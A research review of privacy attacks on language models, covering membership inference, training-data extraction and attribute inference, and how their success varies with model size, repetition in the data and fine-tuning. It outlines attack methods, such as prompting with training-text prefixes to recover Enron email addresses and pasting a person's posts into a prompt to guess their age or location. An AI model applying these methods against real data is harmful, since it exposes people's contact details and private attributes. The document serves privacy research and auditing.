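# Why privacy attacks on language models do not simply succeed more, or less, as models grow

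## Privacy attacks, their measures and what model size means

A privacy attack on a language model is an attempt to use the model to learn information that its developer, or the people whose data it processes, did not mean to reveal. This information may be a passage from the training text, a file in a company's document store, or the age of someone who posts under a pseudonym. Researchers often ask whether larger models are easier to attack. Their answers disagree, partly because they consider different attacks and partly because models of different sizes usually differ in many other ways.

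### Terms

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens in a text. A token is a word, part of a word or a single character. Model size means the number of parameters, which are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Meta's Llama-2-7b, for instance, has about 7 billion parameters. The amount of training text is measured separately, in tokens.

Training adjusts the parameters so as to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. For a text of $T$ tokens it is usually the average

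$$\ell(x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

A token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the sum, and one that it gave a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. Low loss means that the model generally gave the text's tokens high probabilities.

An epoch is one full pass through the training data. Duplication is the number of times the same text occurs in that data. Increasing either one increases the number of exposures. For example, if a paragraph appears on four web pages in the dataset and the developer runs through the dataset twice, the model trains on that paragraph eight times.

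Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns general patterns from a very large text collection. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller dataset, such as a hospital's notes or a firm's emails. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Privacy*, point out that pretraining typically uses each item only once, while fine-tuning often goes through far less text several times. They therefore regard fine-tuning data as a much easier target. Fine-tuning data also tends to be where personal and confidential records are found.

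### Three attacks

In membership inference, the attacker already has a text and wants to know whether it was in the dataset. Revealing this can be harmful by itself. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, gives the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where being in the data discloses the diagnosis. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines the attack as a game. A challenger trains a model on a random sample of data, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker an item from the training set or a fresh item from the same source. The attacker queries the model and guesses which it is. It is important that both items come from the same source. Du and colleagues note that some early tests on language models took their non-members from a later period than their members, so an attack could score well by detecting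 differences between the periods.

The simplest method calls a text a member if its loss falls below some threshold. It needs only the probabilities that the model gives to tokens. Its weakness is that some texts are easy to predict whether or not they were in training (a standard legal disclaimer, say) and some are hard even after training. Stronger attacks correct for this with reference models. In the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues introduced, the attacker

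1. trains many models of the same kind, some with the text in their data and some without it;
2. records the loss of each model on the text;
3. fits a bell curve to the losses of each group;
4. measures the target model's loss and computes

$$\Lambda = \frac{p(\ell \mid \text{text in training})}{p(\ell \mid \text{text not in training})}$$

A large ratio is evidence of membership. If the two curves are right, no other test on the loss identifies more members at the same false positive rate. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) warns that the attack may be weaker than the best possible test if the real losses do not follow a bell curve. The attacker also needs similar data and enough computing power to train the reference models, which is a serious obstacle when the target is a large language model.

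Data extraction attacks try to recover the training text itself. The attacker sends prompts, often the opening words of a document, and collects what the model writes next. Ordinary access to the model's output can be enough, and NIST observes that attackers extract more when they supply more specific and complete information. Attackers commonly generate many candidate continuations and then rank them with a membership inference score. Some studies count only an exact copy of the training text as success, while others accept a close match. The exact standard detects memorization only at higher duplication. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) reports one comparison in which loss revealed inserted Wikipedia passages at 4 duplicates, while exact reproduction began to appear only at 16.

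Attribute inference has two meanings. NIST's glossary defines it as recovering a sensitive detail in a training record when the attacker knows the rest of the record. The more recent meaning, used here, is inferring personal details from text supplied in a prompt. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who collects a person's public posts, pastes them into a prompt and asks the model to guess age, location or religion. For example, someone who recalls coming home from school to watch a sporting event in 2010 is probably around thirty now. The attacker needs the posts and any capable model, but the person's data need not have been in the model's training set.

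How model size could affect an attack depends on where the secret is. If it is in the weights (the parameters after training), the model must have stored some trace of it, so storage capacity is relevant. The secret can also be in a database. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search component finds documents that match the user's question and gives them to the model as context. An attacker may try to find out whether a certain document is in the database, or get the model to print it, which NIST says can sometimes be done by simply asking. The model doesn't need to have memorized the document, because the text is in its context. If the secret is in posts that the attacker pastes in, the attack depends on how well the model draws conclusions from them. Makhlouf and colleagues similarly separate memorization, which drives extraction, from inference, which drives attribute guessing.

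### Measuring success

A membership attack gives every text a score, and the attacker calls a text a member if its score is above a chosen threshold. The true positive rate is the share of members above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members above it. Lowering the threshold raises both. The AUC ("area under the curve") summarizes the attack's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.0.

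Suppose a test with 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. Attack A recognizes 100 of the members with certainty, gives them the top scores, and scores everybody else at random. Its AUC is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Attack B recognizes 100 of the *non-members* with certainty, gives them the bottom scores, and scores everybody else at random. By the same arithmetic its AUC is also 0.55. Now set each threshold so that 10 non-members, or 1%, end up wrongly accused:

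| | AUC | Non-members accused | Members caught | Accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.55 | 10 | about 109 | 92% |
| Attack B | 0.55 | 10 | about 11 | 52% |
| Guessing | 0.50 | 10 | 10 | 50% |

Attack A identifies a hundred people with near certainty, while Attack B is barely better than chance at identifying anyone because it works mainly by ruling people out.

Real attacks can have this problem. On an image classifier that Carlini and colleagues tested, the simple loss attack was right 60% of the time overall but only 48% of the time on the images it ranked as most likely to be members. They therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or less, and *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* describes this as the usual practice. A low false positive rate matters even more outside the laboratory, where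 non-members may vastly outnumber members. If Attack A were run on a million non-members instead of a thousand, a 1% false positive rate would produce 10,000 false accusations and only 109 correct ones.

The measure is unreliable in small tests, because with 1,000 non-members, a false positive rate of 0.1% means just one text wrongly flagged as a member. That is one reason to keep looking at AUC, though a value near 0.5 doesn't prove that every individual is safe.

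Extraction and attribute inference have simpler measures. For extraction, it is usually the share of prompts that get the model to produce the true continuation, and for attribute inference, the share of people for whom the guess is right. These percentages are not on the same scale as an AUC, so it makes very little sense to compare an extraction rate with a membership score. Comparing a small and a large model under the same attack does make sense.

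### Two expectations about size

Many researchers expect larger models to leak more. More parameters give a model more room to store particular examples, and storing an example is one way to lower the loss on it. Some researchers try to measure this room in bits per parameter. NIST calls it intuitive that higher-capacity models are more open to exact reconstruction. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) reports that extraction precision rose steadily across GPT-style models from 125 million to 6 billion parameters.

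Attacks might instead be expected to weaken as models grow, because developers train larger models on more text and make fewer passes over it. One document among hundreds of billions of tokens changes the parameters very little. A model that generalizes well also predicts text it never trained on, so the difference in loss between members and non-members shrinks, leaving the attacker a weaker signal. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the weak results of membership inference on language models to this combination of larger models, larger datasets and fewer epochs. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found that attacks on models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters barely beat guessing in most settings, and gave a similar explanation. It added that members and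 non-members are hard to distinguish in natural text, because a "new" article may share many of its phrases with an old one.

These expectations can both be correct because they concern different changes. The argument from capacity applies when parameters are added and the data stays fixed. The argument from dilution depends mostly on added data, so a developer who enlarged a model without enlarging its dataset would get little of the protection. Wei and colleagues found both effects by varying the two quantities separately. Their 8-billion-parameter model memorized more than their 1-billion-parameter model when both trained on the same 500 billion tokens, but it memorized less when trained on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion. Which effect is larger in a given product depends on how much data was added along with the extra parameters.

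Success also depends on the target and the method. Greater capacity is likely to expose a phone number that appears on a hundred web pages, whereas dilution tends to protect a page that appears once. A stronger attack may also succeed where one that takes little compute fails. Hayes and Shumailov (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, succeeded with LiRA on pretrained models, though the AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

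In an early survey, *Identifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks Stemming from Language Models*, Smith, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2023) sorted attacks by goal, by the attacker's knowledge, and by the stage and type of model under attack. They reported that memorization and the extraction that exploits it increase with model size, duplication and prompt length, while membership inference has near-chance accuracy on sequences that occur only once in the training data. On that evidence, the effect of size depends on the attack, and a single statement about "privacy risk" and scale would be wrong for at least one of them.

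### What changes along with size

Anyone who compares a small released model with a large one is usually comparing several things at once.

The amount of training data is the most obvious factor besides size that differs between models. In the specifications Makhlouf and colleagues list for the models they tested, size and data are only loosely related. From Llama-2-7b to Llama-3-8b, the parameter count rises by about a seventh, while the training text grows from 2 trillion to 15 trillion tokens. If the newer model leaks more or less, the extra billion parameters are a poor first explanation. Llama-2-7b and Llama-2-13b are better for comparing sizes because both were trained on 2 trillion tokens, though the larger one also has 40 layers rather than 32.

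Even a fixed dataset does not isolate size completely, because the number of tokens per parameter falls as the model grows. With 500 billion training tokens, a model with 1 billion parameters gets 500 tokens per parameter, and a model with 8 billion parameters gets about 60. An experimenter comparing model sizes can hold the number of tokens or the ratio constant, but not both. Compute-optimal training fixes the ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter, so the dataset grows with the model.

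The training recipe also differs in the number of epochs, how thoroughly the developer removed duplicates, and the order of the text. Order alone can determine whether a model memorizes a passage. When Wei and colleagues inserted sensitive passages only during the first quarter of training, the final model had not memorized them, but it had memorized more than usual when they inserted them only in the last quarter.

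Architecture includes the number of layers, the length of text the model can take in, and the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. Two models with the same parameter count can differ in all of these. Smith and colleagues cite a comparison in which DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, was less vulnerable to membership inference than BERT and GPT-2. DistilBERT has fewer parameters than either, but its makers also trained it differently, to imitate BERT, so its size may not explain the result.

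Finally, post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant, can teach a model to refuse requests for personal details. A simple extraction prompt then recovers less, though the details may remain in the weights. Post-training also adds data, and Du and colleagues note that the human preference data used at this stage is open to membership inference. A small raw model and a large chat model therefore differ in what they have stored, what they readily output, and which datasets an attacker could target.

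## Recovering email addresses and phone numbers from seven models trained on one corpus

Model size has predicted success better for data extraction than for other privacy attacks. Researchers can also test the effect of size fairly, because some developers have published families of models that were trained on the same text and differ in little besides parameter count.

### Three early scaling relations

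*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known early measurement. It mainly covers GPT-Neo, four models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte public collection of books, web pages, code and other text. The researchers took passages of up to 500 tokens from the Pile, gave the model all but the last 50 tokens, and generated a continuation by taking the model's most probable token at each step. They counted a passage as extractable if the continuation matched those 50 tokens exactly.

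The share of extractable passages rose in roughly a straight line with the logarithm of three quantities: the size of the model, the number of times the passage occurred in the training data, and the length of the prompt. For size the relation was

$$\text{share extracted} \approx a + 0.19\,\log_{10} N$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $a$ is a constant. A tenfold increase in parameters therefore added 19 percentage points, and a doubling added about 6. The fit was nearly perfect, though with only four models that is less impressive than it sounds. As for prompt length, the 6-billion-parameter model reproduced 33% of passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token one. A longer prompt adds nothing to what the model has stored, so a test with short prompts can miss a lot of memorized text.

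These percentages come from a sample that deliberately over-represented duplicated text. On randomly chosen passages, model size made much less difference. With 950 tokens of prompt, the largest model reproduced 7% and the smallest 4%.

Larger models are better at predicting text in general, but this explains only a small part of GPT-Neo's results. Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which were trained on a different web collection. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for the GPT-Neo model of similar size, and larger GPT-2 models did hardly better than smaller ones. Most of what GPT-2 got right was number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases.

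Larger models memorized more within each model family, but the levels differed widely between families. A T5 model with 3 billion parameters reproduced 3.5% of the passages that occurred 100 times in its training data, while a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion reproduced 53.6%. The comparison is loose because T5 models learn to fill in blanks, not to continue a text. An OPT model with 66 billion parameters reproduced less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model, which is about 500 times smaller. OPT's developers had trained it on a deduplicated dataset that only partly overlapped with the Pile. Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether the deduplication or the different content caused the difference, but both are properties of the data.

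### Counting only real contact details

Makhlouf and colleagues, who also studied membership and attribute inference, counted how many real people's email addresses and phone numbers a model would write. This measures the actual harm more closely than testing whether a model reproduces 50 tokens of arbitrary text, which isn't necessarily a privacy violation, since much of the Pile is code and licences.

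The researchers used about half a million public emails from Enron, a collapsed US energy company. The Pile contains a processed copy of these emails. The researchers listed the 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers that occur in both the original emails and the Pile's copy. They then attacked seven models trained on the Pile: four from the Pythia family (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), two GPT-Neo models, and GPT-J (6 billion parameters). The Pythia models are the best test of the effect of size because they share their training data, the order of that data and their general design.

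The attacker in this experiment sends prompts and reads the replies, but cannot see the weights or the token probabilities. Makhlouf and colleagues compared attackers with three levels of knowledge. The first knows only what an email looks like. The second knows what sort of sentence usually precedes a contact detail. The third has the opening words of real training emails that contain such details. Each run consisted of 5,000 prompts to one model at one level of knowledge. They did three runs for each pairing of model and level, for a total of 63 runs and 315,000 replies.

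In a setting the researchers copied from earlier work, GPT-Neo-1.3B wrote an average of 1,632 different strings per run that looked like email addresses, but only 27 of them were on the list. Of 939 strings that looked like phone numbers, 15 were on the list. Counting plausible strings without checking them against the list would have overestimated the leak of email addresses about sixtyfold.

The check has errors in both directions. It covers only Enron, so a real address from another part of the Pile counts as invented. A match also does not prove that the model memorized the address. Many companies build addresses from first and last names, and a model that has learned this pattern may produce a real address by applying it to a common name.

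Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) show in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* how large this second error can be for short strings. They argue that a test should always include comparable text that the model cannot have seen, because success on that text must be due to predictability. They had OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public, complete Wikipedia passages with the next 10 tokens. It succeeded on passages from after its training about 24% as often as on passages from its training data, so predictability accounts for roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization. An email address is often about 10 tokens long, and the Enron experiment had no unseen addresses for comparison.

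Makhlouf and colleagues reply that a real person's contact detail is exposed whether the model memorized it or guessed it. That is a reasonable position on harm, though an attacker who knows a company's address pattern can also guess addresses without a model. The distinction matters more for the effect of model size, because some of the growth in the counts could come from larger models guessing better.

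### Real addresses and numbers by model size

The average number of real values per run was as follows, with 95% intervals:

| Model | Emails, format known | Emails, typical lead-in known | Emails, real text known | Phones, format known | Phones, typical lead-in known | Phones, real text known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1 ± 4 | 0 ± 1 | 2 ± 1 | 3 ± 6 | 3 ± 1 | 7 ± 7 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 7 ± 6 | 0 ± 1 | 15 ± 15 | 11 ± 4 | 3 ± 3 | 5 ± 12 |
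| Pythia-160M | 6 ± 5 | 0 ± 0 | 14 ± 14 | 15 ± 14 | 1 ± 4 | 12 ± 6 |
| Pythia-410M | 88 ± 17 | 3 ± 6 | 75 ± 5 | 45 ± 30 | 7 ± 3 | 35 ± 7 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 172 ± 22 | 27 ± 9 | 163 ± 24 | 58 ± 8 | 15 ± 10 | 58 ± 23 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 263 ± 45 | 18 ± 5 | 184 ± 59 | 90 ± 36 | 22 ± 4 | 74 ± 25 |
| GPT-J-6B | 374 ± 75 | 114 ± 16 | 413 ± 44 | 76 ± 17 | 59 ± 4 | 180 ± 23 |

Email address leakage rose sharply with model size. With format-only prompts, Pythia-160M produced 6 real addresses per run and Pythia-1.4B produced 263, so a model about nine times larger leaked about 40 times as many. The ratio is uncertain because 6 is a small count, but the increase is far too large to be noise.

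The address-like strings that larger models wrote were also more likely to be real. With format-only prompts, 0.3% of these strings were real for Pythia-70M, 4.1% for Pythia-1.4B and 7.5% for GPT-J. GPT-J wrote fewer such strings than Pythia-1.4B (4,963 against 6,382), so its higher count of real addresses didn't come from more attempts.

More knowledge did not always help the attacker. Format-only prompts recovered about as many addresses as real training text did, and far more than prompts based on typical lead-in sentences. Makhlouf and colleagues suggest that the format-only prompts worked because they resemble the beginnings of the Enron emails. The lead-in sentences have no particular connection to Enron, so they may have led the models to produce real addresses from elsewhere in the Pile, which the check would have missed.

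### Where size stops predicting the count

The models rank differently for phone numbers. With format-only prompts, GPT-J produced 76 real phone numbers per run and Pythia-1.4B produced 90, even though GPT-J has over four times as many parameters. With real training text as the prompt, GPT-J produced 180 and Pythia-1.4B produced 74.

To judge these differences one has to know why the intervals are so wide. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a run, and each average comes from only three seeds. With so few runs, the estimate of how much runs vary is itself unreliable, and the standard formula compensates with a large multiplier. If $\bar{x}$ is the average and $s$ the standard deviation of the three counts, the interval is

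$$\bar{x} \pm 4.30\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{3}} \approx \bar{x} \pm 2.5\,s$$

With many runs, the 4.30 would shrink to 1.96 and the square root would be larger. This is also why the table can contain an entry like 1 ± 4, even though no run can recover a negative number of addresses.

For Pythia-1.4B, an interval of ± 36 implies that the phone number counts typically varied by about 15 from run to run. This variation is about as large as its lead over GPT-J, so there is no good evidence that the smaller model leaks more phone numbers with format-only prompts. The results support only the claim that the larger model did not leak more. With real training text, GPT-J clearly leaked more, with an interval of 157 to 203 compared with 49 to 99 for Pythia-1.4B.

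A likely explanation is that GPT-J had stored more phone numbers but the format-only prompts did not bring them out. This would fit Carlini and colleagues' finding that some memorized text appears only after a long, specific prompt. An auditor using only the format-only prompts would conclude that going from 1.4 to 6 billion parameters made no difference to phone number leakage, while one using real training text would conclude that it more than doubled the leakage.

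The comparison also mixes two model families. Within Pythia, the number of phone numbers recovered with format-only prompts rises with each increase in model size (3, 15, 45, 90). It also rises from GPT-Neo-125M to GPT-Neo-1.3B to GPT-J (11, 58, 76), which Carlini and colleagues treated as one family. The count fails to rise consistently with size only when the two series are combined.

GPT-Neo-1.3B and Pythia-1.4B are a closer comparison because they are nearly the same size. With format-only prompts, Pythia-1.4B produced more real addresses, 263 against 172, and the intervals do not overlap. With the lead-in sentences, GPT-Neo-1.3B produced more, 27 against 18, but the intervals overlap, so the reversal may be chance. Pythia-1.4B had the higher average in the other four comparisons, though several of those gaps were also within the variation between seeds. Makhlouf and colleagues point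 out that the two models had different training settings, so even the clear difference can't be attributed to architecture alone.

The intervals include variation between attack seeds but not between training runs of the same model. Nobody trained a second Pythia-1.4B, for example, to see whether it would leak a similar amount, so the true uncertainty about the effect of size is somewhat larger than the table suggests.

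### Repetition in the training data

Across all 63 runs, the attack recovered 1,843 different real addresses and 1,091 different phone numbers. Which ones it recovered depended heavily on how often they occurred in the training data. An address in an email signature, for instance, appears in all the messages its owner sends and in every reply that quotes them.

| Occurrences in the training data | Email addresses recovered | Phone numbers recovered |
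|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| 2–3 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 4–5 | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 6–13 | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| 14–49 (phones: 14–45) | 2.5% | 6.4% |
| 50 or more (phones: 46 or more) | 26.9% | 26.3% |

The attack recovered 3 of the 1,806 addresses that occurred once and 1,191 of the 4,422 that occurred at least 50 times. Addresses that occurred 14 or more times were 20% of the total but 83% of those recovered.

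This is strong evidence that the models were mostly remembering addresses rather than guessing them. There is no obvious reason why a model that only applied a naming pattern would do over a hundred times better on the addresses it had seen most often. The evidence is less clear for phone numbers that occurred once, because colleagues' numbers often share all but their last few digits, which makes them easier to guess.

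The recovery rate for addresses barely changes over the first few repetitions and then climbs steeply, whereas Carlini and colleagues found a straight-line increase. The difference probably comes from the attack. Carlini and colleagues supplied the text leading up to each passage, but most prompts in the Enron experiment were not aimed at any particular address, so an address had to be prominent enough in the model to come up without a specific cue.

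The analysis pools all seven models, so it can't show how size and repetition interact, such as whether larger models output an email address after fewer repetitions in the training data. If so, people whose details appear only a handful of times would be safe from small models but not from large ones.

Repetition in the training data can change how much text a model reproduces, even when model size is fixed. Carlini and colleagues compared models with 1.5 billion parameters, one trained on an ordinary web dataset and another on a version from which its developers had deleted every 50-token string that occurred more than once. For passages that occurred fewer than 35 times in the original dataset, the first model reproduced 3.6% and the second 1.2%. Deduplication did not help for passages that occurred more than about 100 times, probably because it missed so many near-copies. It can also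 miss contact details, because an email address is much shorter than 50 tokens and can survive in fifty emails that are otherwise different.

### Books and larger models

The models in the Enron experiment date from 2021 to 2023 and are small by current standards. The most detailed evidence on larger models concerns books. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 200 books on 14 models with up to 72 billion parameters. Models memorize books by the same mechanism as private records, and a book is long enough to show how unevenly a model memorizes.

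They moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time. For each position they computed the probability that the model, given the first 50 tokens, would write exactly the next 50. This is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

$$p = \prod_{t=51}^{100} \Pr(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Such products are normally tiny. Even if the model gave every correct token a probability of 90%, $p$ would be only about 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if $p$ was at least 0.1%, and reported the share of the book that these passages covered. When they ran the procedure on books published after the models' training, it flagged only copyright notices and well-known quotations.

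For randomly chosen passages from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books, extraction rates were higher on average for large models than for small ones. Even the highest average rate, for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, was only about 0.6%, but the amount memorized varied widely between books. That model had memorized about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and almost all of *1984*. For most of the 200 books studied, the figure was below 2%.

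In three models that all had Books3 in their training data, the effect of size depended strongly on the book. The share of *Harry Potter* that could be extracted with a probability of at least 1% was 0.4% for Pythia 12B, 25% for Llama 1 65B and 91% for Llama 3.1 70B. For *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel, the shares were 0.34%, 0.27% and 0.38%. At a stricter threshold of 50%, the share of *Sandman Slim* was higher for Pythia 12B (0.26%) than for Llama 3.1 70B (0.12%). These amounts are too small for the reversal to mean much, but they do show that almost six times as many parameters made practically no difference to this book.

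Models of similar size also memorized very different amounts of the same book. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 49% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek v1 67B. The developers of the last two have not disclosed whether they used Books3, so part of the gap may reflect differences in training data. That can't be the whole explanation, because Cooper and colleagues found similar differences for *Harry Potter*, which all of these models had very probably trained on in full.

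It also can't explain the difference between Llama 1 65B and Llama 3.1 70B, which come from the same company and both trained on Books3. Newer Llama models generally memorized more from specific books than older ones of about the same size, possibly because a larger web collection also contains more copies of a popular book and more quotations from it. They did so despite training on much more text, though dilution alone would have had the opposite effect. Results also vary widely among commercial systems. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) recovered 10% of a book or less in most attempts on four such systems, but nearly the whole book in a few.

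A model may have memorized parts of a book even if its extraction rate is low. Cooper and colleagues found that a 50-token passage could have a probability as low as $10^{-21}$ in Llama 3.1 70B and still be far more likely than similar text from outside the training data. That is evidence of memorization, but no attacker could draw enough samples to obtain the passage.

How fast extraction grows with model size also depends on the text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, also counted near-copies, with up to five token edits in a 50-token passage. They could extract 240 passages of *The Great Gatsby* with Llama 2 7B, 535 with the 13B model and 4,324 with the 70B model. Growth was slower on Wikipedia, where exact extraction from OLMo 2 rose from 0.69% of passages at 7 billion parameters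 to 1.02% at 13 billion and 1.61% at 32 billion.

Whether a test counts near matches or only exact ones can change the apparent effect of model size. For *The Great Gatsby*, larger models spread more of their probability over slightly altered versions, so a test that accepts only exact copies misses more for the largest model. Cooper and colleagues found the reverse for Pythia models on Enron emails, where exact copies made up a sharply increasing share as the models grew. For contact details, only exact matches are of much use to an attacker, because an email sent to an address with one wrong character will either fail to arrive or go to someone else.

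## Fine-tuning one model family from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on different texts

The effects of text and model size are hard to separate in pretrained models, because the developer chose the training data and usually mixed it all together. With fine-tuning, researchers can train every size of one model family on the same new text, then start again from the same base models with a different text. *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) reports an early test with T5 models of 60 million to 3 billion parameters, in which memorization rose with size on both news summaries and medical dialogues.

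Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith ran a larger test in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026), using five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each size on FineWeb (general web pages), The Stack (source code) and WildChat (people's conversations with ChatGPT). Each run made one pass over a million sequences of 128 tokens. They used the same learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, for every size.

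As in Carlini and colleagues' test on GPT-Neo, a sequence counted as memorized if the model, given the first 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly. Base models can already reproduce some sequences, so the researchers excluded those from their main analysis.

### Growth with model size

The share of memorized sequences, $m$, roughly followed a power law in the number of parameters, $N$:

$$m = c\,N^{b}$$

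Here $c$ is a constant for each text. With $b = 0.4$, doubling the model's size raises the share by about a third, whereas the share would double if $b$ were 1.

| | FineWeb (web) | The Stack (code) | WildChat (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share memorized at 0.5B | 0.010% | 1.8% | 4.2% |
| 1.5B | 0.025% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| 3B | 0.048% | 2.7% | 5.9% |
| 7B | 0.086% | 4.4% | 10% |
| 14B | 0.18% | 8.1% | 15% |
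| Fitted exponent $b$ | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| 95% interval for $b$ | 0.74 to 0.92 | 0.15 to 0.72 | 0.15 to 0.63 |
| Fitted growth from 0.5B to 14B | 16-fold | 4.2-fold | 3.7-fold |

The shares are approximate and follow from the reported accuracy of a predictor that flagged 1% of sequences in a second sample as likely to be memorized. If a fraction $p$ of the flagged sequences were memorized, and these made up a fraction $r$ of all memorized sequences, the overall share memorized is $0.01\,p/r$.

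Carlini and colleagues had found that in pretraining, a tenfold increase in model size adds a fixed number of percentage points to the rate. In this experiment, the same increase multiplied the rate by about 2.5 on chat, 2.7 on code and 6.8 on web pages. The power law fit better than Carlini and colleagues' formula on all three kinds of text.

However, five sizes are too few to establish the shape of the curve, and the power law fits code and chat only roughly. On The Stack, the share rose by half between 0.5B and 3B, a sixfold increase in size, then tripled between 3B and 14B, a less than fivefold increase. Extending the fitted line to larger models could therefore underestimate how much they memorize. The two largest sizes also had only one run each, although repeated runs of the smaller ones gave almost identical exponents.

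### Differences between texts at one size

Borkar and colleagues also fine-tuned three models of similar size, from different families, on six texts. The shares memorized were:

| Fine-tuning text | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Llama-3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb (web pages) | 0.015% | 0.034% | 0.048% |
| PG-19 (books) | 0.053% | 0.061% | 0.16% |
| OpenWebMath (mathematics) | 0.31% | 0.82% | 0.69% |
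| The Stack (code) | 2.56% | 3.97% | 3.23% |
| WildChat (chat) | 4.09% | 4.60% | 6.12% |
| Enron (email) | 4.59% | 2.94% | 4.11% |

The share for Pythia-1.4B was about 300 times higher on Enron emails than on web pages. Increasing the size of Qwen models 28-fold, from 0.5B to 14B, multiplied the share by only about 4 to 16. These two figures come from different model families, and Pythia had an unusual advantage on Enron because it had already been trained on those emails in the Pile.

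Qwen allows a fairer comparison. The 1.5B model's memorization rate was 86 times higher on Enron than on FineWeb, and 135 times higher on WildChat. These gaps are smaller than 300-fold but still much larger than the effect of size. The smallest Qwen model memorized about 4.2% of its chat data, while the largest memorized about 0.18% of its web data. If the FineWeb power law held far outside the tested range, a model would need more than 500 billion parameters to memorize web pages at the 1.5B model's rate for chat.

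The choice of model family, which also changes the pretraining data, made a difference of about threefold at most on any one text.

The rate for code is 3.97% in this table but 2.0% in the earlier one, probably because the higher figure still includes sequences the base model could already reproduce, which would be common in code. WildChat's rate is the same in both tables, so the comparison between chat and web pages doesn't depend much on whether those sequences are counted.

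### Repetition within the fine-tuning data

Each run made only one pass over the data, but some passages appeared in it many times, because people paste the same prompt into a chatbot repeatedly and a company's emails share the same disclaimer. In Borkar and colleagues' data, memorized sequences often had many copies, while almost all the others were unique. For Pythia-1.4B, the number of copies and how well the text compresses were enough to tell memorized sequences from the others with an AUC of 0.96 on WildChat and 0.88 on Enron.

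Much of the memorized text was also harmless. The examples from FineWeb include cookie notices, a research firm's disclaimer and Bible verses, and those from PG-19 include the standard notice at the front of Project Gutenberg's books.

A rough estimate suggests that duplicates account for much of the gap between chat and web pages. After the researchers removed near-duplicates, Qwen 1.5B reproduced 1.9% of WildChat sequences at least approximately. Approximate matches were about three times as common as exact ones, which implies an exact rate of around 0.6%, compared with 4.6% when duplicates are included. The rate for chat would then be about 19 times the rate for web pages, down from 135 times. The true ratio is probably somewhat higher, because removing duplicates would lower the rate for web pages too.

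The gap shrinks less for code. Excluding near-duplicates and text the base model had already memorized, Pythia-1.4B memorized about 7,000 sequences from The Stack and about 70 from FineWeb, a 100-fold difference, down from 170-fold. There is no similar figure for Enron, so the share of its 300-fold gap due to repeated emails is unknown.

Borkar and colleagues removed duplicates only from the analysis, so the models had still trained on every copy. These estimates therefore do not show what would happen if a developer removed duplicates before training.

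Removing near-duplicates also leaves templates, in which most of a passage is fixed and a few details change. To study these, the researchers took every 8-gram (a string of eight consecutive tokens) in a sequence's 50-token continuation and counted its occurrences elsewhere in the fine-tuning data. They then compared each memorized sequence with non-memorized ones that were about equally easy for the base model to learn, meaning that they had a similar loss before fine-tuning and a similar drop in loss after one training step.

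Even among such matched sequences, the memorized ones had far more overlap. In one WildChat group, the median number of 8-gram matches was 5,100 for memorized sequences and 105 for the others. A 50-token continuation contains 43 8-grams, so about 120 full copies would produce 5,100 matches, although a larger number of partial copies could too.

Pythia-1.4B on Enron was an exception, because its non-memorized emails had more 8-gram overlap than its memorized ones. Borkar and colleagues suggest that short strings from headers and disclaimers occur throughout the emails, memorized or not. When they counted 32-grams instead, memorized emails again had more overlap. For this kind of data, repeated long passages seem to matter more than repeated short phrases.

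### Predicting a large model's memorization from a small one

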